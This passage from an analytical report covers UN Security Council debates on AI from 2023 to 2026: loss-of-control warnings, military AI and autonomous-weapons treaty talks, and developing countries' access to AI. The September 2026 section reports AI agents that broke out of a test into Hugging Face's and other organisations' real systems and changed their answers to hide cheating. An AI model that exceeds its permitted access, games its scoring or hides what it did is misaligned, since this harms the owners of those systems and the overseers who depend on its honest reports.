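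Slovenia moved the other way. It had raised an existential threat in 2024, but in 2025 its president complained about hallucinations, a much more ordinary problem. Korea's president spoke of AI escaping human control, as his country's ambassador had in 2024. The most exact wording came from outside the Council, in Guatemala's proposed red lines against AI that improves or copies itself. Those abilities would make an escaped system especially hard to stop, because a copy could survive after engineers shut down the original, and each improvement could make it harder to regain control.

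### Counting the statements

In the table below, a member "named" loss of control if it said in its own speech that AI in general could get out of human control or turn against people. Statements about autonomous weapons, misuse, or the need for regulation and oversight do not count. A member "hinted" at the danger if it spoke of AI dominating people, threatening human existence or needing to remain under control, without saying that it might escape human control.

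| Meeting | Named loss of control | Hinted at it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China, Ecuador, Mozambique | Albania, Japan, Russia |
| December 2024 | Korea | China, Russia, Slovenia |
| September 2025 | Korea | Russia, United Kingdom |

The row for 2025 contains only the statements discussed above, so its numbers are minimums. Deciding which statements count as hints involves some judgement. In 2023 Japan's minister said that people should control AI, "not the other way around". Albania's ambassador reported that some "more alarmist" voices saw a risk to civilisation, and thought that such rapid development rightly raised serious questions. Russia's representative said no AI system should call people's moral and intellectual autonomy into question. A stricter reader would leave out all three and might also drop Ecuador, which raised alignment as a question, but would still find more members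 naming the danger in 2023 than in 2024.

Turnover in the Council's membership made that fall look smaller rather than causing it. China, Ecuador and Mozambique were still on the Council in December 2024, and all three either dropped the point or softened it. Of the five members that had left, only Albania had hinted at the danger. Of the five that replaced them, Korea warned of it clearly and Slovenia hinted at it. Without the new members, nobody would have named the danger.

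It does not explain the 2025 statements either. Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom had all been members in December 2024. Britain had changed governments since its first statement, but the new government had been in office for five months by the December meeting, and its representative did not mention superintelligence there.

### The meeting of September 2026

France did not mention loss of control in 2023 or 2024. Its 2023 statement was mostly about disinformation, cyberattacks and peacekeeping, and its 2024 statement announced a summit in Paris on subjects such as AI's environmental impact and market concentration. In September 2026, France called the Council meeting that dealt most directly with loss of control. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting's purpose as discussing the risk that people lose control of advanced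 AI.

This appears to have been a formal meeting. France called it as president of the Council, members met in the Council's chamber, and Security Council Report announced it as a high-level briefing. The Council had also discussed AI three weeks earlier, on 2 September, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* calls that discussion an informal interactive dialogue. Such dialogues are private and do not count as Council meetings.

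Four people briefed the members. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed them in advance in speaking order: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and then, both by video link, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. France invited three AI companies, whereas Korea had invited none a year earlier. The three included the company whose agents had broken out of their test and the company whose systems those agents had broken into.

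The speakers could now cite actual incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face lasted five days, and the company counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

These incidents fall between malfunction and escape. The agents went beyond their instructions and, according to Bengio, changed their answers to hide their cheating. But engineers found out and regained control. METR, which investigated the July break-in, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, a much narrower aim than acquiring power or avoiding shutdown.

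Bengio used the incidents to answer many people's suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a form of marketing. He said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour, and that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He also rejected the companies' defence that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told members, arguing that the companies had chosen it and could choose to slow down.

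The four differed in what they asked for. According to Stanciuc, Bengio wanted governments to license the most advanced AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He proposed common standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of power grids and similar systems to warn each other.

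Altman's principle sounds almost as strict as a licence, but it differs in who judges the evidence. Under a licensing system, a public authority decides whether a company may go ahead. If the company decides for itself, it has a commercial interest in going ahead, and its executives may accept evidence that an outsider would find too weak. Common standards would help only if someone other than the developer applied them.

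Amodei identified two main risks: misuse, and a loss of control if AI's abilities grow faster than developers' means of controlling them. Of these, Clark, the other Anthropic co-founder at the Council, had named only misuse in 2023. One of Amodei's proposals was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. An international convention already bans these weapons however they are made, so such a ban would be easy to accept but would add little to existing law. It would also not address loss of control. His proposal for tests and verification, which would let states examine the most advanced models, is more relevant to that risk and close to what Bengio had requested in 2025.

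The companies' presence also changed what governments argued about. China called for shared global governance, The News International reported, while Britain wanted common standards and the United States refused any international control. The three governments thus disagreed mainly over who should deal with the danger. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) summarized the warnings as being about systems that might soon improve themselves and escape human control. Mozambique had described roughly the same danger in 2023, with weaker evidence.

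### Is this language cheap?

Almost everything governments told the Council about loss of control had no consequences for the speaker and bound nobody. Security Council Report's forecast for the first meeting stated that "no outcome is anticipated", which proved true of all three meetings. Ecuador and Mozambique raised the danger in 2023 and left it out in 2024, and nobody asked them why. China called for a pause button but did not say who would press it or how. Russia told the Council in 2023 that it opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, then spoke in 2025 of a risk to human existence. A government that fully believed that warning would find it hard to rule out in advance every institution able to enforce a remedy.

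Speeches and declarations can still help prepare an agreement if they settle what it should cover. The best example is the British summit of 2023. Its declaration was not binding, but the governments behind it also commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs, and Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models. A government is less likely to pay for such tests if it considers the danger imaginary. Speakers in the Council two years later could draw on the report's findings, but very little of this depended on the Council. Britain had planned its summit before the Council's July 2023 meeting and invited the participants itself.

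Mozambique's treaty proposal shows another way a speech can matter later. It set a condition that others can check, credible evidence of an existential risk, whereas vague phrases such as "existential threat" set none. The incidents of 2026 do not clearly meet that condition, because they endangered companies' computers and not humanity. But they make it harder to dismiss AI systems acting against instructions as fiction, and a government that wants a treaty can now ask the others what further evidence they would accept.

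The two views can best be compared on the proposal for incident reporting. Bengio and Altman, who disagree about much else, both asked for it on 23 September, and by early October the United States and China had reached their narrow agreement on the subject. Despite the timing, the Council's debate probably did little to produce the agreement, because their leaders had put AI on their agenda before the Council met and negotiated without it. The debate may do more to spread the agreement. Most of the Council's other members have no advanced AI industry and would be the last to learn of an incident, and they have now heard the head of a leading AI company say that such reporting is needed.

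## How did members argue about AI in war?

Many more governments worried about armies handing decisions to AI than about AI escaping human control. In December 2024, all fifteen Council members raised the military uses of AI, while only Korea said outright that AI might get out of human control. Most members wanted humans to keep control, or at least oversight, of military AI. But they had several technologies in mind, and human control requires something different for each.

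### What does "human control" require?

Targeting software searches intercepted calls, drone video and other intelligence, then suggests whom or what to attack. A person approves or rejects each suggestion, but has real control only with enough time and information to judge it and the freedom to refuse it. An officer who sees only a name and a score cannot check how the software arrived at them. People also tend to trust a computer's advice when they are tired or hurried, which psychologists call automation bias. To keep officers in control, an army would have to limit how many suggestions each officer handles and keep records of why officers accepted them.

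An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself after a person has activated it. Simple versions, such as naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, have been in service for decades, and few governments object to them. Most concern is about weapons that search a wide area for vehicles or people, because the person who launches one may not know what it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration, and require that a person be able to step in. Under such rules, people would exercise much of their control before the launch, by deciding where and for how long the weapon may operate.

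United States policy on these weapons, set out in a Pentagon directive, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the phrase "human control". An army can meet that standard without having a person approve every strike.

In nuclear command, AI could detect an attack, pass on orders or advise leaders. Speakers who raised the subject usually said that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons. That is a fairly easy promise to make, because no government openly wants a computer to decide, but it doesn't cover the information the leader relies on. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If AI had filtered the signals and recommended a response, a human would still have made the decision, but might have had no grounds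 to doubt the alarm. Human control therefore has to cover the warning system as well as the launch.

Speakers often did not distinguish between these uses. Guyana's ambassador, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, mentioned drones that watch civilians, weapons that pick their own targets and AI that outflies human pilots, and wanted "appropriate global regulations" for all of them. She was right about the pilots. In a contest run by the American military in 2020, an AI system beat an experienced fighter pilot five times out of five, although only in a simulator that gave it perfect information about its opponent's position. There was less evidence for her claim that armies were already authorising weapons to choose targets. Even two years later, activists could point to only a few such uses of armed drones in conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more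 talks* (2026).

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not solve all these problems. An army could still use targeting software as long as someone approved each strike, and the treaty would not affect computers that warn of a nuclear attack.

### Treaty, principles or neither?

The table places each member under its main request about military AI in December 2024, according to the UN Security Council's record.

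| Request | Members |
|---|---|
| New binding rules | Algeria, Ecuador, Mozambique |
| Regulation or standards, without saying whether they should be binding | Guyana, Malta, Sierra Leone |
| Voluntary principles and guidelines | Japan, Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Compliance with existing law | France, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| Prudence, above all by the major powers | China |
| No new rules yet | Russia |

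None of the five permanent members asked for a treaty. Of the other members that did, only Ecuador spoke specifically of autonomous weapons. Algeria and Mozambique wanted binding rules on military AI in general, which would be harder to agree on because armies also use AI for translation, maintenance and supplies.

At the first meeting, in July 2023, Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He repeated the deadline at both later meetings. Portugal supported a binding treaty in the September 2025 debate. On the first day of that debate, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the General Assembly that the world needed rules on AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ukraine's army depended heavily on drones, so the country had something to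 lose from such rules.

Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, argued that states could still make binding agreements about technology. His evidence was the draft UN convention against cybercrime, which they had just agreed in talks that Algeria chaired. But governments are likely to be much more reluctant to sign a weapons treaty, because it would restrict their own armed forces, while the cybercrime convention is directed at criminals.

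The case for voluntary principles is partly practical. Countries that build AI weapons are more likely to accept a text that does not bind them, and officials can agree on one in months. Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check, because a drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's approval or attacks by itself, and an army could change that software after an inspector left.

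The main voluntary text was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. In the Council, Blinken listed its guidelines among American achievements, and Japan and the United Kingdom praised the declaration. Governments that join agree to test their systems, train the people who use them, review new weapons for legality and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a statement that humans should stay in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before opening the text to other countries in November 2023.

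Governments can also stop following such a text without breaking any law, which is the best argument for a treaty. By September 2025 Kratsios was citing only American law as the standard for American forces.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked all countries, especially the major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, respect each other's security concerns and avoid an arms race. He also wanted weapons systems to stay under human control, but he did not say which weapons China would give up. In Geneva, China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it has defined them very narrowly. Under its 2018 definition, such a weapon must work without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn to go beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China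 little.

Russia rejected both routes. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said it was still too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI, and pointed out that the expert group in Geneva had not even agreed on its terms. In September 2025 Russia added that "responsible use" was a label whose meaning other countries would decide. It had a point, since the United States and its partners had written most of the voluntary principles. But Russia could propose its own definition, and in Geneva it could also have blocked any definition it disliked, because the talks there work by consensus.

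### What did the General Assembly decide?

Korea and the Netherlands submitted a draft resolution on AI in war to the General Assembly in October 2024. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for the draft, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and six states abstained. Hwang, the Korean ambassador, cited this support at the Security Council's December 2024 meeting. Five days later, the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239.

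The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on the opportunities and risks, with a focus on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. This focus avoided overlap with the talks in Geneva and made the resolution easier to support. The large majority therefore shows that states wanted to discuss targeting software, intelligence and similar uses, but gives little indication of whether they wanted a treaty.

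Guterres published the result, report A/80/78, in June 2025. It contains the replies he received and a summary of them. Governments hoped for faster and more accurate decisions but feared escalation, errors and the spread of the technology to armed groups. Guterres had recommended a dedicated process, but the Assembly chose something smaller. Its follow-up, resolution 80/58, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

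The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons separately each year since 2023. In the table, those votes stand beside the one on resolution 79/239.

| Adopted | Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 78/241 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 79/62 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2024 | 79/239 | Other military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 |
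| December 2025 | 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The vote totals hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States, which had voted for the first of these resolutions, voted against the 2025 one. A large producer's position matters more to a weapons treaty than a few extra votes from countries that have no such weapons.

### How did the REAIM summits end up?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were the other main attempt at voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". About 60 countries also endorsed it, but China did not.

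The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed its 20 principles. The United States and China did not. The endorsing countries affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also called on governments to share information about their oversight, but only where national security allows.

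The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off with restraint but each has a reason not to restrain itself. Delegates also said that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. So the lower number does not prove that fewer governments accept the principles. But supporters had defended the voluntary approach as a way to bring in the countries that build these systems, and by 2026 the two most important ones had stayed out.

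### Did the claims about Gaza hold up?

At the first meeting, speakers mostly described weapons and dangers in general terms. In December 2024 Slovenia's Ondina Blokar Drobič referred to a specific war, citing reports of AI targeting in Gaza, particularly in crowded residential areas. She said many civilians had died as a result. Guyana mentioned reports from the Middle East of drones watching and sometimes attacking civilians. In September 2025 Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, spoke of Sudan and Ukraine as well as Gaza.

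The first part of Slovenia's claim about Gaza is well supported. Israel's army has described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender, which identified suspected militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war and was wrong about one time in ten. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

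The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the army's records. The officers spoke anonymously but gave consistent accounts of a system they had used.

It is harder to say how many of the deaths in Gaza the software caused. According to the same officers, commanders allowed strikes on junior militants even when they expected 15 or 20 civilians to die. People set those limits, and a strike within them could kill a family even if the software had identified the right man. The software may have raised the death toll by supplying far more targets than analysts could have found. In that case, the harm came as much from the speed of targeting and permissive orders as from errors, and requiring a human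 to approve each strike would not have prevented it.

Of the other two wars, Ukraine has clearer evidence of AI use than Sudan. In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person usually picks the target first, so these weapons are only partly autonomous. In Sudan, the army and its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, have both killed civilians with drones, but there is little public evidence that AI chose the victims. A drone flown by a person can be just as deadly, so speakers who use drones as an example of AI in war risk blaming AI for deaths that did not involve it.

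### Pakistan's three lessons

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, gave the Council an example from his own country. India and Pakistan had fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Asif said that a nuclear-armed state had, for the first time, used autonomous munitions and fast cruise missiles able to carry nuclear warheads against another. He drew three lessons:

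- AI makes it politically and practically easier to use force.
- It leaves less time for decisions, and so for diplomacy.
- It breaks down the boundaries between cyberattacks, physical attacks and information warfare.

The "autonomous munitions" were probably Harops, Israeli-made drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of them. A Harop can home in on a radar signal by itself, but an operator can also guide it by camera and call off the attack. India said it had struck Pakistani air-defence radars, the kind of target the Harop was designed for. India has not said how its forces operated the drones, so Asif's description may be accurate but is unproven.

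India did use cruise missiles, and its leaders have praised the BrahMos, which flies at almost three times the speed of sound, for its performance. India describes the missile as conventional, while Pakistan insists it could carry a nuclear warhead. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said in July 2025 that the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos was nuclear. This strongly supports the lesson about time, but the time was short because of the missile's speed, not because of AI.

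The lesson about countries resorting to force more easily is more doubtful. India opened the fighting with missiles and bombs from piloted aircraft, risking its pilots' lives. Asif also did not mention Pakistan's own drones, although India said Pakistan had sent several hundred across the border in one night.

On the first day of the conflict, India had already called its strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said they were aimed at terrorists. In October 2025 an Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said the army had used AI during the fighting to combine intelligence and assess threats. If so, the clearest known use of AI in that conflict was to support human decisions. India has also been wary of a treaty. In 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

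The discussion became more concrete when speakers named specific wars, because others could check their claims. Naming a war also let governments accuse their opponents. Pakistan's account was useful to the Council, but it came from one side of a recent war.

### What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported the result at the American meeting in the Council a month later. Blinken said the two presidents had affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fu said they had affirmed that nuclear weapons "must be under the control of humans" and had both called for prudence in developing military AI.

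In the Lima statement, the United States and China jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so four of the five permanent members had now publicly accepted the principle. Russia had not made a comparable pledge. The Lima statement was not a treaty, and neither Blinken nor Fu described a way to check compliance. It covered the final decision but did not limit how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that reach a president.

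The General Assembly addressed the wider problem in December 2025, in resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. A government can sincerely intend to leave the launch decision to humans and still refuse to let other countries discuss how its warning systems work, but the refusal makes its promise harder to trust.

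### Did states meet the 2026 deadline for a treaty?

Members did not argue about AI in war at these meetings. The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. They hold a major review conference every five years, and the one in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet Guterres's deadline.

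Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that were in favour of negotiating a binding instrument or open to it. That is a clear majority of the members, although some of the states counted as open may have serious reservations. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

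The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of what he reports about the closed sessions is second-hand. He describes how the text lost its content over the week:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
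2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives beside all the important words, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate".
3. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
4. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it was a plan to negotiate "an instrument" containing prohibitions and restrictions, without saying whether it would be binding.
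5. By half past three, Russia's objections had removed the prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

States then agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Nebenzia had told the Council in 2024 that the Geneva group was the proper place for the subject. In Geneva, the Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, so Russia's real objection was not to the forum.

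The agreement moves the group forward slightly, from formulating "elements of an instrument" to drafting the instrument itself. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Since Russia and the United States can each also block the final text, two more years of work may well end with voluntary guidelines.

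### The Council's debate three days later

The Council held another open debate on 24 November 2026, under Latvia's presidency, about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres told members that killer robots "must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called on states to urgently start negotiating a binding treaty.

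With five weeks left in office, he was asking states to begin negotiations, a smaller request than before. ABC News describes his 2026 deadline as one for starting negotiations, but he had told the Council in 2023 and again in 2025 that states should conclude them by then.

His position on the other uses of AI had changed little since 2024. He said that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI targeting, and that putting AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe". This time he also warned that AI must not become a "convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability. This matters in the dispute over Gaza because if an officer blames the software and the army replies that the officer made the decision, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

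The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said in the same debate that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Her principle is broader than the one at issue in Geneva because "technology" and "method" also cover targeting software. An army could comply with a future treaty on autonomous weapons and still violate her principle if its officers approved targets too quickly to judge them.

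Governments that want a treaty soon could negotiate one outside the Geneva convention, and Løvold argues that they will now have to. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after the convention had failed to produce a ban. Most countries joined the mine ban, and even some that stayed out stopped exporting mines. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same difficulty. Countries could agree on strong rules fairly quickly without the major military powers, but those that feel threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty might not keep to them.

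## What did developing countries ask for, and who took up their case?

Several developing countries told the Council that their limited access to AI was itself a threat to their security. They asked for money, training, technology and a say in making the rules. China and Russia supported them and criticised American trade policy, while Britain pointed to research it was already funding in Africa. Some training followed, but in February 2026 Guterres was still trying to raise $3 billion for a global AI fund.

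### How could unequal access threaten peace?

No speaker set out the whole argument, but together their statements make four connected claims:

1. Countries without computing power, data and skilled people have to get AI from foreign companies.
2. The same shortages leave them poorly defended against AI-made disinformation and cyberattacks.
3. Foreign suppliers, and the governments that regulate those suppliers, gain influence over how these countries run their affairs.
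4. This inequality causes resentment, which can lead to instability or conflict.

The claim about dependence is well supported. In July 2023 Mozambique's Manuel Gonçalves told the UN Security Council that the data, computing power, electricity and skills needed for AI "are not evenly distributed across the globe". Guterres reported to the General Assembly in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) that 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84 per cent.

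In September 2025 Algeria gave the Council figures on internet coverage in Africa. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 38 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68 per cent of people worldwide. Most Africans who were offline lived within reach of a mobile broadband signal, but many could not afford a phone or the data, so better coverage alone would not connect them.

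Speakers offered much less evidence about weak defences. In December 2024 Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, blamed Africa's growing vulnerability to AI-driven disinformation on its still-developing digital infrastructure, but gave no example. In 2023 France had mentioned disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic, but did not say that AI had produced them. Poor internet connections also limit how many people an online campaign can reach. The evidence that cyberattacks can overwhelm a small state is stronger. In 2022 a criminal gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the government declared a national emergency. The gang is not known to have used AI, but AI could make such attacks cheaper.

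Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, made the claim about sovereignty most forcefully. He told the Council in December 2024 that the AI divide threatened "the sacred right of nations to chart their own courses", but did not explain how. Most countries import aircraft and medicines without losing their independence. AI may be different if a government relies on it for many services at once and a foreign company can switch it off overnight. The Biden administration's planned cap on chip sales showed that another government could also restrict the supply.

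Bendjama had a stronger case on who makes the rules. Guterres's advisory body had looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, according to *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a summary by the Canadian research institute IISD.

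The link between resentment and conflict was only an assertion. Gonçalves warned in 2023 that AI could become a source of conflict by reinforcing inequality, and in 2024 Guterres predicted permanent instability, but neither named a conflict that a technology gap had caused. Political scientists have linked civil war to inequality between ethnic groups within a country, but that doesn't show that a gap between countries has the same effect.

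There was clearly resentment by September 2025, at least among governments. Somalia warned the Council of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone compared AI to earlier inventions that had harmed Africans. The phrase "digital colonialism" usually means that rich countries take data, minerals and cheap labour from poor ones and sell finished products back to them. Some of this happens. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. But colonial powers ruled by force, whereas a government buying AI can usually choose between American and Chinese suppliers or run an open model itself.

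### From general concern to specific requests

In July 2023 Mozambique was the only one of the three African members to present unequal access to AI as a possible threat to peace. Ghana and Gabon were more interested in what AI could do for peacekeeping, though Gabon's representative said the benefits would disappear when the peacekeepers left unless local people learned to use the new tools themselves.

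Other developing countries on the Council said little about it. Ecuador briefly supported closing the digital divide. The United Arab Emirates, a rich country with large AI ambitions, was more worried that rigid rules would hold back emerging economies. Brazil's ambassador mentioned inequality only in his opening paragraph, which he then said ChatGPT had written.

In 2023, Mozambique made a vague request for a "global digital pact" under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge with beginners. By December 2024, the requests in the UN Security Council record were more specific.

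| Country | Main requests in December 2024 | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana | A global AI fund and a network of training centres | Donors and the UN |
| Sierra Leone | A global AI fund, local expertise and stronger regulators | Donors, the UN and the African Union |
| Mozambique | Training for women and young people, technology transfer and technical support | Donors and technology companies |
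| Algeria | A part as "equal architects" of international work on AI security, plus training and infrastructure | Countries that already lead that work, and donors |

The requests had become more specific largely because Guterres's advisory body had published its proposals that September. Guyana and Sierra Leone both cited the body when they asked for a fund, and the network Guyana wanted was also the body's idea. Their support shows that the fund appealed to two of the countries it was meant for, but they hadn't come up with it independently.

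Technology transfer would be harder to arrange than a fund because private companies own most of the technology, and their governments cannot simply give it away. Sierra Leone wanted transfers on "mutually agreed terms", which would leave each company free to refuse. Open-weight models already provide part of what Mozambique asked for, but a country still needs computers and trained people to adapt them.

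Algeria's main request would cost little money but require leading countries to give up some influence. The UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue partly met it by letting Algerian experts and diplomats take part in assessing AI on formally equal terms. Taking part does not give them the means to test the most advanced models, which is why Bendjama also asked for training in security assessment.

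These governments were also taking steps of their own. Bendjama described Algeria's research strategy for 2020 to 2030 and a conference the country had just hosted for more than 500 African start-ups. Mozambique was drafting a cybersecurity law, and the African Union had adopted an AI strategy for the continent.

### Chinese and Russian complaints about trade

China supported developing countries and added its own complaint about restrictions on technology, without naming the United States. In July 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called equal access to AI crucial and accused "certain developed countries" of forming "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological progress. In December 2024 his successor, Fu Cong, objected to "small enclaves with high walls", the UN interpreters' version of "small yard, high fence". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security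 adviser, had used that phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies.

Those controls mainly targeted China. On 2 December 2024 the United States blacklisted 140 more companies, nearly all of them Chinese, and restricted sales to China of a type of memory chip needed for advanced AI. China retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Two weeks later Fu told the Council that such barriers disrupted global supply chains, without mentioning China's own export ban.

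At the time, the American controls did little direct harm to most African countries, which were not trying to buy many advanced chips. The planned cap on chip sales, announced a few weeks later, strengthened Fu's argument because it would have applied to many countries that were not American rivals.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, also spoke up for the Global South, warning of "new forms of colonialism and discrimination". His main example of discrimination, however, was NtechLab, a Russian facial-recognition company that the United States had blacklisted eight days before the meeting. Nebenzia said the company had once beaten a team from Google in an American competition, and suggested that Washington was getting rid of a competitor.

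Washington had given a different reason, that Russian authorities used such software against peaceful protesters. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights had found that Russia violated the rights of a man whom Moscow police tracked down with facial recognition after he protested alone on the metro. NtechLab is therefore a poor example of the problem African members described. At the same meeting Kanu asked for protection against the use of AI for "surveillance and other forms of social control".

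Nebenzia was right that investment in AI is very unequal, but he misdescribed one of his figures. He said global public investment in AI could reach $632 billion by 2028. The research company IDC had forecast that amount for all spending on AI, including by businesses.

None of the four countries in the table mentioned American trade controls in December 2024. They wanted help from anyone who would provide it and had little reason to take sides. China and Russia drew more attention to these countries' demand for access, but also used it in disputes that were mainly about Chinese and Russian companies.

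### Who offered help?

The British representative, James Kariuki, told the Council in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* that Britain had provided £58 million for research laboratories working on responsible AI in six African countries, with more planned for 2025. That averages less than £10 million per country, which can pay for researchers and equipment but not for a national computing network. A donor can also easily change its mind. Two months after Kariuki spoke, Britain announced that it would cut its foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

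China mostly offered training. In September 2024 it promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. It had already held a first workshop in Shanghai that month, and it held another in Beijing in May 2025, each for officials from dozens of countries. It is unclear whether China held all ten. Chinese companies have probably done more to widen access to AI by releasing capable open-weight models, though for commercial reasons.

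Russia said it would provide technical help and carry out joint projects, and announced an AI network for the BRICS group of emerging economies and other interested states. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, gave no budget or number of places. The American export programme of 2025 offered complete AI systems, but as products for sale.

Training is easier to deliver than computing power, but its results are hard to measure. Guterres's report praises a German programme for officials and claims that more than 87 per cent of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An official cannot carry out a national strategy alone, and the figure does not show what would have happened without the course. A better test would be whether the graduates' ministries could choose, check and run an AI system without outside help.

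### What happened to the AI fund?

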